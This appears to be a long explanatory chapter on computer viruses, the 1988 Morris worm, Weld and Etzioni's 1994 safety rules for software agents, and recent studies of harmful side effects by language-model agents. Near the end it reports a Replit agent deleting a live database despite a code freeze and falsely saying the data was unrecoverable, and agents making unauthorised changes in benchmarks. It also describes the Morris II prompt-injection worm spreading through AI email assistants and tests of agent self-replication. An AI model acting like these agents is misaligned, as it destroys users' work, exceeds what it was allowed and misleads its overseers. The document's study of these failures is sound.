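The proof does not depend on how the detector works or how fast the computer is. Turing had used a similar contradiction in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

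Cohen argued that watching what a program does, instead of reading its code, would not avoid the problem. A compiler, for example, acts as a virus only when somebody gives it certain text to translate. A detector has to examine that text, which is itself a program, to predict whether the compiler will act as a virus.

### What an imperfect detector can do

The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program, so it does not show that protecting a computer against viruses is impossible. A detector can still catch every virus if it is allowed to reject some harmless programs. If it labels *C* a virus, the label is wrong only because *C* then infects nothing, and the user loses nothing of value by not running it. This caution becomes a problem when the detector also rejects programs that people need.

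Cohen wrote that a suitable detector can find any particular virus. His sample virus began with a fixed row of digits, so the computer could refuse to run any program that began with them. An attacker who knew about this check could change a digit, and the defender would then need a new check. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number of viruses.

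Even a mediocre detector can end an outbreak. In a hypothetical example, 100 programs contain a virus, and each infected program infects two others before somebody removes the virus. The tenth round of infection adds 102,400 infected programs. If a detector blocks 60 per cent of new infections, each infected program infects 0.8 others on average, and the tenth round adds about 11.

This calculation assumes that the detector misses infections at random. But a virus writer can test a virus against the detectors in common use and release it only after they all miss it. Those detectors will then block none of its infections until someone updates them.

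A recent study of checking programs written by AI agents supports the same distinction between chance and design. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved that no checker whose approvals rest on verifiable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. He then ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on some he had built to contradict the checker, and concluded that the obstacle was "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidents such as the one at Xerox, but less reassuring about viruses, because adversaries write them.

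Pérez-Acle also considered a checker that judges only a program's first *T* steps. It can always judge them correctly by running the program in isolation for that long, but for some programs no reliable method is much faster. A practical checker can avoid judging every program by allowing only those on a list. The list must include every program the checker has to allow and none it has to refuse, but it can omit other harmless programs.

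In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligent machines. They concluded that no program can decide for every other program whether it will harm people, though they acknowledged that people use ordinary software every day without such a guarantee. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues reached a similar result for arbitrary AI models, but pointed out that developers can still prove a system safe if they build it from parts already proved safe.

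### Defences that do not rely on detection

Cohen also considered ways to limit how far an undetected virus could spread, all of which restrict what people can share or do.

| Defence | How it limits a virus | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Users share nothing, so a virus stays where it started | Nobody benefits from anyone else's work |
| Compartments | Users share only within their own group | Groups cannot exchange programs, and anyone who belongs to two groups can carry a virus between them |
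| Fixed functions | Users can read mail or look up records but cannot add or change programs | Nobody can develop software on the system |
| Flow distance | The system blocks information that has passed between users too many times | It blocks harmless information that has travelled just as far |
| Flow lists | The system records everyone who has affected a file, and accepts only approved combinations of people | Exact records need impractical amounts of computing and storage |

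Under the flow-distance rule, information gains one unit of distance each time one user shares it with another, and a program's output takes the largest distance among its inputs. For example, if a program at distance 2 receives a file at distance 8 from another user, everything it produces afterwards has a distance of at least 9. If the limit is 8, nobody can use the output, even if the program only counted the words in the file.

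A limit of 1 would let Bob accept Alice's programs without worrying about whom Alice trusts. It would not protect him from Alice, or from a stranger who offered him a program directly. Flow lists can protect him from the stranger by letting him refuse any program that a named reviewer has not approved, but the reviewer would have to examine everything Bob wanted to run.

Exact tracking takes too long, so a practical system has to estimate where information has been. A system that estimates cautiously will sometimes block harmless files. Those errors accumulate, and Cohen argued that they make the system less and less usable until its users are practically isolated. He concluded that sharing and security against viruses might be incompatible.

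That conclusion is reasonable for complete security, but Cohen's measurements show that partial security can require little effort. He advised administrators to use separate accounts, without special rights, for their everyday work. He estimated that a few simple changes of procedure would slow an attack by several orders of magnitude without making the system less useful. These changes would lengthen *T* in the inequality and give the operators time to respond.

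Removing a virus is difficult if the computer stays in use. The virus can reinfect a program that somebody has just cleaned, much as the Xerox worm crashed machines that people had just restarted. The removal program therefore has to work faster than the virus spreads, or the operators have to cut off some users while they clean those users' files. In the early 1970s, programmers on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, had tried the first approach on a harmless self-copying program called Creeper. According to Shoch and Hupp, the programmers wrote a second program, Reaper, that moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and shut them down.

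Backups may not help if a virus waits for months before it does any damage, because the operators will have copied it into their backups by then. Cohen noted that they could delete every file written since the virus first appeared, but they would then lose months of work and have to discard the recent backups.

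## The Internet worm of November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, a research network that then linked about 60,000 computers. The worm broke into computers without their owners' consent, and unlike the Xerox worms it had no stop command. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's opinion in his criminal appeal, Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant the worm to spread widely but use too little computing time to be noticed. He had written a rule to limit the copies on each machine, but it let through far more than he expected, and computers across the United States slowed down or crashed.

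### From Wednesday evening to Friday night

The worm could run on two common kinds of computer, both using Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It got in through flaws in two standard network programs, by guessing passwords, and by using lists of trusted computers whose users could log in without a password. From each machine, it searched for others to attack.

In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Eugene Spafford, who had fought the worm at Purdue University, compiled a chronology from email and postings. The "load" below is roughly the number of programs competing for a computer's processor.

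| Eastern Standard Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, 5 pm | Somebody runs the worm at Cornell, perhaps as a last test |
| 6 pm | The worm infects a public-access computer at MIT |
| 9 pm | People at Stanford discover it |
| 10.04 pm | It enters a gateway computer at Berkeley, where two programmers soon notice an unusual load |
| 11.40 pm | Berkeley researchers identify two of its routes and start shutting off network services |
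| 11.49 pm | It reaches the University of Utah, where the load climbs to 100 within an hour |
| Thursday, 12.21 am | It infects Princeton's main computer, which crashes at a load of 68 |
| 2.38 am | Peter Yee posts a warning to a mailing list: "We are under attack" |
| 3.34 am | A friend of Morris posts an anonymous warning |
| 5.54 am | Keith Bostic of Berkeley mails out a repair for the mail program |
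| 11.30 am | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the links between the military and research networks |
| 9.20 pm | Purdue staff confirm a simple way to stop the worm installing itself |
| Friday, 5.20 pm | Bostic posts the final repairs |

The court's opinion states that Morris released the worm from the MIT computer, to hide the fact that it came from Cornell.

Administrators noticed the heavy load on their machines before they knew its cause. A group at MIT's Media Lab mistook the worm for a runaway local program, stopped it and went out to dinner, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team, who call the program a virus. Spafford suspected a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. His machines were so overloaded that he could not read his mail, which included Bostic's warning.

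Many sites reacted by shutting down their mail service. Eichin and Rochlis considered this a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the repairs were coming by mail. Disconnecting a site from the network completely kept out both the worm and the repairs. Some administrators who received the first repair wrongly thought they were safe. On Thursday afternoon Purdue's staff found that the worm had returned to machines with repaired mail programs. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that this repair alone was not enough, but had not publicised it. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the other programming flaw by about eight that morning and mailed his colleagues, who did not read the message for another 12 hours.

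Teams at MIT and Berkeley translated the worm back into readable code by Friday morning and established that it destroyed nothing. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report for Congress, most sites were free of it by Friday evening. Stray copies kept trying to infect machines until early December.

### The warning that came too late

Morris soon discovered that the worm was reinfecting computers much faster than he had planned. He contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning. Bradner's 1989 slides, *Worms, Viruses, etc*, reproduce the text. Sudduth wrote that a virus might be loose on the Internet, passed on the words "I'm sorry", and listed three steps to prevent further infection. He added that he hoped it was a hoax.

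The message had to pass through a relay computer that was out of service for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis write that the message took 20 hours to get past the relay and another six to reach MIT. However, the time stamps they print show that it took nearly 47 hours to reach the computer that ran the mailing list, and that it reached MIT early on Saturday, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. By then most sites had removed the worm.

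One of Sudduth's three steps closed the flaw that Wang found later that morning, which nobody described publicly until after seven in the evening. If Sudduth's message had been delivered promptly, administrators who trusted an anonymous message could have closed the flaw almost 16 hours sooner. The message would still have come too late for Berkeley, Stanford and Princeton, which the worm had reached before midnight or soon after.

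In terms of the inequality *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*, Morris needed no time to understand the worm, because he had written it, but he had no way to act. He had deliberately made the worm hard for other programmers to kill, so he could not kill it himself either. He could only ask thousands of strangers to kill it, over the network that the worm was clogging.

### A limit on growth with the wrong setting

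Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and give the worm away, so a new copy normally checked whether another was already running. If it made contact, one of the two, picked at random, would stop. Morris worried that administrators would exploit this by running a decoy that responded like a copy of the worm. To defeat decoys, he gave each new copy a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check permanently. Spafford called such copies "immortal".

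The court describes the rule a little differently, as an instruction to duplicate at every seventh positive answer, but the arithmetic is the same. If the worm reaches a machine 70 times, about

70 × 1/7 = 10

copies never stop. After 140 arrivals there are about 20. Without any rule there would be 70 and 140, so the rule made copies accumulate at a seventh of the speed but never made them stop accumulating.

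Morris had a second safeguard in mind, which was that copies disappeared when somebody shut a computer down, typically every week or two. If a computer restarts every ten days and can carry two permanent copies unnoticed, the one-in-seven setting is adequate as long as no more than 14 copies arrive in those ten days. One machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7.30 on Thursday morning. If they had all succeeded, 14 copies would have arrived in the first 28 minutes, and the machine would have had about 32 permanent copies by 7.30.

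To hold 225 arrivals to two permanent copies, Morris would have had to let only about 1 in 112 skip the check. But a decoy could then have stopped nearly every copy that reached a machine, which was the danger he was trying to prevent. He could have avoided this conflict by limiting something else, such as how long a copy could run. If every copy had stopped after an hour, the Chicago machine would at any one time have held only about four copies that had skipped the check.

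The rule's failure also increased the arrival rate, because a machine running many copies attacked others faster, perhaps in proportion to the number of copies. Each overloaded computer therefore helped to overload others.

The check was also unreliable when copies did perform it. A copy marked to stop kept gathering targets and guessing passwords before it quit. If several copies reached an uninfected machine within a few seconds, one answered later arrivals and the others never checked again. Eight simultaneous arrivals could therefore leave seven copies that nothing in the worm would stop. On a slow machine, the exchange between two copies could time out, leaving both running, so the check was most likely to fail on machines that already had too many copies. Ten copies is therefore a low estimate for a machine that the worm reached 70 times.

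Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading, while Eichin and Rochlis considered the timing errors more important. All three agreed that reinfection made people notice the worm. A better limit on reinfection would have kept the computers from overloading, but it would also have given the worm more time to spread unnoticed. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have gone undetected for weeks while it changed information in files.

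Cornell's inquiry concluded that such an experiment belonged in an isolated environment, and that the computer science faculty would have helped Morris set one up. A test on a few isolated machines might well have exposed the timing errors. But it would have been a poor guide to the rate of reinfection, which depended on thousands of machines attacking one another. To predict that rate, Morris needed to estimate how many times the worm would reach each machine, and the court found that his guess was too low.

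### How many machines, and at what cost

The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers started as a guess. On Thursday evening two MIT officials told a television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied the 10 per cent to the whole network. Eichin and Rochlis, whose colleagues gave the interview, call the infection rate "a pure guess". The calculation would have been unjustified even with an exact count at MIT, because the share of vulnerable machines varied from site to site. Staff at one SRI research centre in California found the worm on between a third and a half of more than 120 machines, but none of the machines it attacked at the University of Pennsylvania were susceptible.

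A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 machines was more accurate. That estimate at least rests on reports from several sites, but people affected by the worm may have been more likely to reply. Spafford put the infected share at under 5 per cent, which also means fewer than 3,000 machines. The bottom of the Harvard range looks too low, since a Stanford user reported that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on that campus, which would mean more than 1,250 infections there alone.

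The cost estimates are less reliable. The same Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million, a range too wide to be of much use. Two government laboratories estimated their own losses, mostly in staff time, at $72,500 for NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 for Lawrence Livermore, which together exceed his minimum. The court estimated that the cost at each installation ranged from $200 to more than $53,000.

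Bradner quotes a figure of $98 million for downtime, which he credits to the trade paper *Network World*. Nearly 1,850 installations would have had to lose $53,000 each to reach that total. The figure is hard to believe unless the paper counted every idle hour at every disconnected site as a loss. Nobody found any lasting damage from the worm, so all these figures are essentially estimates of what people's time was worth.

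### Emergency teams, an ethics statement and a conviction

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, held a meeting to review the incident. The participants concluded that an informal network of Unix experts had stopped the worm with little help from official procedures, and they recommended a permanent crisis centre. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the Internet's first network, soon set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. Its job was to coordinate the response to emergencies, collect information about flaws and repairs, and promote precautions. Spafford attributed the decision to create the team partly to another break-in on 29 November, but Bradner dated the team to the middle of that month, before the break-in.

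In *The Internet Worm*, an article for the Association for Computing Machinery, Spafford (1989) worried that the team's mandate covered only two of the Internet's many networks. He also noted that the team was recruiting volunteers from government bodies and government-funded laboratories, and apparently very few from universities and industry, where people had found the solution.

The Internet Activities Board, a technical group that oversaw the network's standards, issued the statement *Ethics and the Internet* in January 1989. The statement declared that it was unethical to deliberately seek unauthorised access, disrupt the network, or waste people's time and computing capacity through such actions. It also called negligence in network-wide experiments irresponsible and unacceptable. The negligence clause fits Morris's case best, because it applies even if he meant no harm. The board could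 not punish anyone who ignored the statement.

In June 1989 GAO reported that no organisation was responsible for the Internet as a whole. During the attack, users had not known whom to tell. Staff at Los Alamos had received conflicting advice about repairs and had no Unix expert to judge it. GAO recommended that the President's science adviser coordinate an interagency group to take charge of security policy. It also doubted whether prosecutors could easily use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 in such cases, because nobody had yet applied it to a case involving a worm and it did not define some of its terms.

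A jury nevertheless convicted Morris under that act. In May 1990 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage, not just to enter the computers. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in 1991. An earlier version of the law had required knowledge for both access and damage, but when Congress rewrote the provision in 1986, it placed the word "intentionally" only before the part about access. A person who deliberately enters other people's computers is therefore liable under that provision for the resulting loss, even if it results from a mistake.

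### Remedies, and what later worms showed

Opinions about punishment ranged from prison to a reward. Some people argued that Morris had done a service, and that the vendors and operators who had neglected security should be punished instead. Spafford compared this to blaming an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal, and warned that excusing vandals who claimed good intentions would encourage more of them. His comparison fits users who could not repair their software, but it fits vendors who sold software with known flaws less well. The threat of punishment seems to have made Morris more careful without stopping him, since the law had been in force for two years when he released the worm, and he disguised its origin.

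Punishment also depends on finding the author in a country with a suitable law. In May 2000 a program called ILOVEYOU spread around the world by email from the Philippines. Prosecutors there dropped the charges against the suspected author because the country had no law against what he was accused of doing.

Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, thought that better software mattered more than condemning criminals. In a posting that Bradner reproduces, he wrote that the worm had depended on simple mistakes that people could and should have repaired long before. Several users had reported the dangerous setting in the mail program to Berkeley years earlier. More than a month after the attack, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied repairs. One large vendor told GAO that for a single repair it had to prepare about 12 versions for its different machines and test them to avoid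 introducing new flaws.

Later worms showed that a repair does little good until operators install it. Microsoft had released one six months before the Slammer worm of January 2003 and another two months before WannaCry in May 2017, but both worms still infected huge numbers of unrepaired machines. WannaCry slowed down after a researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running. This check acted as a kill switch, probably unintentionally, and Morris's worm had nothing like it.

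Eichin and Rochlis favoured diversity among computer systems. Most computers on the Internet were never in danger because they were a different type or ran different software, and they compared this to genetic diversity in biology. Spafford objected to promoting incompatible systems. People across the country had been able to help one another because they knew the same software, and he expected a determined attacker to get through anyway.

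Both arguments are sound, and ILOVEYOU offers some support for diversity. According to GAO's *Information Security*, the damage was limited to people who used Microsoft Windows. GAO told Congress that once a recipient opened the attachment, the program tried to send itself through Microsoft's mail software to everyone in that person's address book. But Windows was so common that the program could spread worldwide through its users alone. If each infected computer reaches ten others before somebody cleans it, an outbreak dies out only when fewer than one in ten of the computers reached are vulnerable, and few organisations would accept that much variety in their software.

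Central coordination had the widest support in 1989 and made some progress. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* reports that Jack Brock, who had directed GAO's report, told a House hearing in July 1989 that operators had strengthened security on many computers. Eleven years later, in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Brock (2000) told the Senate that the ILOVEYOU worm showed a need for better alerts and coordination.

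Slammer spread too fast for better coordination to have stopped it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues calculated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In 1988 the Berkeley researchers worked fast but still needed about an hour and a half after the first infection there to identify two of the Internet worm's routes. Only repairs and filters already in place could have prevented most of the Slammer infections.

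Researchers have since built worms that spread through language models. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated one in a test environment and named it Morris II. It was a message that made an AI email assistant copy it into replies, which carried it to other assistants. *RepliBench* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether AI agents could copy themselves without help. The models of early 2025 could write self-spreading programs but had trouble keeping copies of themselves running, and the institute judged that they did not yet pose a credible threat. Much more capable models have appeared since then.

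The flaw that Morris II exploits is harder to fix than those the 1988 worm exploited. Programmers could correct the earlier flaws by changing a few lines of code, but a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should read from instructions it should follow. Many assistants also run on the same few models, so a message that works on one assistant may work on many others.

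## Weld and Etzioni's safety rules for software agents, 1994

The Internet worm followed a procedure that Morris had written in advance. By the early 1990s, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington were studying programs that worked out their own procedures, which they called softbots, short for "software robots". A user told the softbot what result they wanted, and it chose the commands to produce it. Users no longer needed to know the commands, but as a result nobody checked them.

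In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined telling a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent, which it does by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up to tape. They also imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. Both machines follow their instructions literally, a danger Wiener had warned about. Weld and Etzioni predicted that society "will reject autonomous agents" unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. They gave no evidence for this prediction, and they meant the paper mainly as an appeal to their colleagues.

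The law in the title comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who published three laws of robotics in 1942. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Weld and Etzioni asked four questions about putting the first law into practice.

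1. How should programmers define "harm" formally?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
3. What should an agent do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
4. When should an agent stop a person from harming herself?

### Checking a plan before carrying it out

Weld and Etzioni's method starts from a planner, a program that takes a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Each action is listed with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. An ordinary planner accepts any sequence that reaches the goal, including one that deletes the documents.

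Weld and Etzioni let the agent accept any plan that reached the goal without breaking a rule. They had considered having it score every possible outcome so that it would prefer less harmful plans, but it might then have had to examine every plan to find the best one. Rules can express less than scores, but a planner can check them much faster.

A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. Wherever the condition holds at the start, it must still hold after every step of the plan. The paper's rule for protecting files is, in slightly simplified notation,

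dont-disturb(*on-tape*(*f*) or *file*(*f*)).

Here *f* stands for any file, so every file on the disk at the start must always be on the disk, on tape or both.

The constraint doesn't require the agent to correct anything that was already wrong. Under a rule against making a user's files readable by others, for example, the agent can leave a file readable if it was readable when the agent started. Such rules can never contradict one another, because an agent that changes nothing obeys them all. The definition also doesn't protect files that the agent creates. This is convenient for temporary files but risky if the agent produces valuable work during a long task.

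Suppose the disk is 93 per cent full and deleting paper.tex, which is not on tape, would bring it down to 89 per cent (the figures are invented). Without constraints, the plan is to delete paper.tex. With the constraint, the planner checks the effects of deletion against it before adding the action to the plan. Deletion makes "paper.tex is a file" false, which violates the constraint unless paper.tex is on tape. The planner can then repair the plan in four ways.

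| Repair | When the planner can use it | In the disk example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing | Unavailable, because paper.tex exists |
| Confront | The action does harm only in certain circumstances, which the planner can prevent | Unavailable, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | Another step can keep the rule true despite the effect | Copy paper.tex to tape first |
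| Refuse | Always | Drop the deletion and look for another way to free space |

The repaired plan copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it from the disk. The document is always on the disk, on tape or both, so the plan never breaks the rule. If the machine had no tape drive and no other way to free space, the agent would refuse the user's request.

Each check takes time proportional to the number of effects times the number of conditions in the constraints. With 5 effects and 20 conditions, that is about 100 comparisons. Weld and Etzioni could not give a similar limit for the whole search. Ruling out some actions may shorten the search, but it may also make the planner look for much longer plans or search forever.

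Weld and Etzioni reported no systematic tests. Their guarantee holds only if the agent knows everything relevant, nobody else changes anything while the agent works, and every action has exactly the effects in its description. They thought the most important open problem was how to relax the first two assumptions.

### Leaving things as they were

Some conditions need to hold only when the agent has finished. To search compressed mail files, for example, an agent has to uncompress them, which a dont-disturb constraint would forbid. The second kind of constraint, "restore", lets the agent uncompress the files as long as it recompresses them afterwards. Weld and Etzioni called an agent that obeys its dont-disturb constraints "safe" and one that obeys its restore constraints "tidy".

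The planner first finds a safe plan and then adds a cleanup goal for everything the plan would leave changed. It also checks the cleanup, since wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. If it cannot achieve one cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next. Dont-disturb constraints therefore override the user's orders, which override restore constraints.

Because the planner ignores tidiness at first, it may choose an action that nothing can undo, even when another action would have reached the goal without any mess. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they investigated because, they explained, most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. Compressing a file can be undone, but deleting the only copy cannot, so somebody has to identify such irreversible actions beforehand and write dont-disturb rules for them.

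Neither constraint covers things that an agent has to use up. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, for example, and it is hard to specify how many it may break. Weld and Etzioni suggested telling the agent to use as little as possible, but it might then have to compare every plan to find the one that uses the least.

On the fourth question, Weld and Etzioni suggested extending both constraints to other people, so that an agent would try to stop users from violating the constraints and would clean up after them. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. The agent might put things away while someone was still using them, or neglect useful work to keep looking for danger.

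### Who lists the harms

Weld and Etzioni designed the form of the rules but did not say who should write them or how that person would know the list was complete. Their own file rule has gaps. An agent could replace the text of paper.tex with an empty page without breaking the rule, because the file would still exist. A year-old copy on tape would also satisfy the rule, unless somebody had described editing as an action that makes the tape copy out of date. NORAD's engineers had made a similar omission when they failed to account for the moon.

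A few months before Weld and Etzioni's paper appeared, Clarke (1993), an Australian information systems consultant, reached a pessimistic conclusion about rules in general. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments about a design. Many of the failures in the stories come from how robots interpret words. A robot ordered to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, and a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. Other failures come from missing knowledge, as when one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it, and neither knows that they are poisoning somebody.

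The laws can also conflict. In the story that introduced them, a robot ordered to approach a source of danger circles it instead, at the distance where the order and the robot's self-protection balance. In another story, a robot obeys the first law by locking people out of a control room, because it can keep an energy beam steadier than they can.

Clarke tried to repair the set of laws by adding others that seemed implicit in the stories, including one against building robots that were exempt from the laws. The additions made the set more complicated and created new problems. He concluded that nobody could reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules.

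Fiction is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Asimov needed the laws to go wrong in his stories, and he was relieved that they were ambiguous enough to keep supplying plots. The constraints in the 1994 paper avoid two of the problems with Asimov's laws. They refer to definite conditions, such as the existence of a file, so the agent doesn't have to interpret "harm". An agent can also always comply by doing nothing, whereas Asimov's first law forbids harm through inaction and may leave a robot with no lawful choice. The poisoned milk is a better objection, because a planner checks only the effects that somebody has listed for its own actions.

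Clarke also thought that a real set of laws would have to come from a political process, which would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program. Broad rules such as "do no harm" cover almost everything but are hard for a program to apply. A planner can apply precise rules easily, but they miss cases their writers didn't think of. Asimov's laws are still used as examples, though. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes them among hand-written constitutions for robots.

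### A list that nobody enforces

Also in 1994, website owners began listing what other people's programs should avoid on their sites. Web crawlers, which retrieve pages by following links, had swamped some servers with requests and fetched the same files repeatedly. Some had opened pages where a visit had side effects, such as casting a vote. According to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), Martijn Koster devised a remedy after crawlers overwhelmed his site.

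The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) records the agreement that most crawler authors on a mailing list had reached by 30 June. A site's administrator puts a text file called robots.txt at a fixed address. The file names particular crawlers, or all of them, and lists the parts of the site they should not visit. For example, "Disallow: /tmp/" means those crawlers should not visit anything under that address. If there is no file, crawlers may visit the whole site.

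This convention relied on site operators, who knew their own sites and would suffer the harms, to list those harms. But according to the document itself, the convention was "not enforced by anybody". Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, explained that the design had ruled out special network protocols and any changes to servers or to the programs that visited them. A site could therefore adopt the convention at once by adding a text file, but crawlers could easily ignore it.

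Most crawler authors had good reason to cooperate, since they had caused the trouble by accident. Koster's *ANNOUNCE*, a message of 3 July 1994, reported that most robots in operation already used the method or that their authors had promised to support it soon. Companies that profited from ignoring a site's restrictions had less reason to cooperate. eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* compares the file to a "no entry" sign in an open doorway and reports that many robots ignored it. Its example is Bidder's Edge, whose robots had searched eBay's site although eBay had tried to keep them out. In 2019, Google noted that the convention was still unofficial after 25 years. The internet's standards body has since made it a proposed standard in Koster, Illyes and colleagues' *RFC 9309*.

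### Penalties instead of lists

Later researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score, tried to make agents avoid side effects without anyone listing them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites two examples. In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for making states of the world unreachable. In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues showed that an agent could learn which changes were irreversible from the order of its observations. For example, an agent that often sees a whole vase become broken, but never the reverse, can infer that breaking a vase is permanent.

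In simplified form, such a penalty changes the score to

reward − *β* × (share of states that the agent has made unreachable),

where the designer chooses *β*. Suppose that deleting the only copy of a document earns 10 points and makes 30 per cent of states unreachable, while compressing old logs earns 8 and loses nothing. If *β* is 20, deletion scores 4 and the agent compresses the logs. If *β* is 5, deletion scores 8.5 and the agent deletes the document.

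Copying the document to tape first would keep those states reachable and avoid the penalty, so the penalty can lead to the same repaired plan as the dont-disturb rule, even though nobody mentioned tape. But this simple version counts all lost states equally, so it doesn't distinguish breaking eggs for an omelette from destroying a thesis. With a high enough *β*, the agent won't make the omelette. Designers still have to decide which losses matter, but they do it by setting weights instead of writing a list.

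Some recent tools check an agent's actions from outside the language model, which is closer to what Weld and Etzioni's planner did. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions Progent, which grants each action only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents built on language models can attempt far more than a softbot could, but nobody has given them a complete description of what each command changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents' access to files. Of these, 44 per cent involved overwriting or otherwise altering files, 39 per cent deletion and 17 per cent leaked secrets. A rule against deletion alone would have missed most of the cases. A restore constraint would not help with a leaked password, because the disclosure cannot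 be undone.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined failures by coding assistants and found data loss in 31 per cent of them. Tasks that changed something caused the vast majority of severe incidents, while tasks that only read files were comparatively safe. Both studies started from cases where something had gone wrong, so they can indicate what kinds of damage agents cause but not how often they cause it.

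Controlled tests give some idea of how often agents make changes they were not permitted to make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of permitted changes. The agent made a change that was not on the list in 15.2 per cent of runs, with rates ranging from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. For instance, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on a related internal ticket.

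The researchers wrote the lists of permitted changes themselves and had three other people judge a sample. The three reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and that majority agreed with the researchers on 72 of them. On some other changes they reached no majority. So people don't fully agree on what a request permits, even for ordinary office work. An agent can ask for confirmation before making a change. In a smaller test on three models, this policy cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent but lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points.

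In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on 150 programming tasks. The models completed 95 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 37 per cent without causing a harm that the researchers were checking for. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. One agent prevented the duplication by emptying the first file. The researchers had selected tasks on which weaker models had already done harm, so the result doesn't show how often agents do harm in normal use. Reviewers also judged only 84 per cent of 25 sampled tasks to be valid tests.

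Chen and colleagues inspect only the final state, as a restore constraint does, so they would miss an agent that gave everyone access to a private file and then removed that access before finishing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks every change during the task, as a dont-disturb constraint does.

Asking an agent to be tidy can be dangerous if nobody specifies what to preserve. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) analysed 437 cases in which a small change to a harmless request had led Claude 4.5 Haiku to do damage. In 100 of them, the changed request asked for a "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" result, and the agent treated source files and backups as clutter. Weld and Etzioni's tidy agent would have kept those files, because it measures tidiness against the disk's original state.

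### The deleted database, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. According to SaaStr, the business community he founded, he had told the agent to change nothing during a "code freeze" and had repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told him he could not recover the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he did.

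Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts. The Stack pointed out that he had not published his exact prompts, that "production" was a grand word for a quickly built test project, and that Replit's documentation described how to undo such changes. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called the deletion unacceptable.

A restore constraint would not have prevented the deletion, because it allows any temporary change. It might have led the agent to put the records back, since a backup existed. But a planner whose description of the system didn't include the backup would have found no way to restore the records and would have abandoned that goal.

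A dont-disturb constraint on the live records would have prevented the deletion if a program had checked each command against it. But a rule modelled on the paper's file example, which permits deletion of anything with a backup, would have allowed the deletion. The checking program would also have had to identify the database as live. Lemkin himself had not realised that it was, because he assumed that Replit kept the development and live versions in separate databases.

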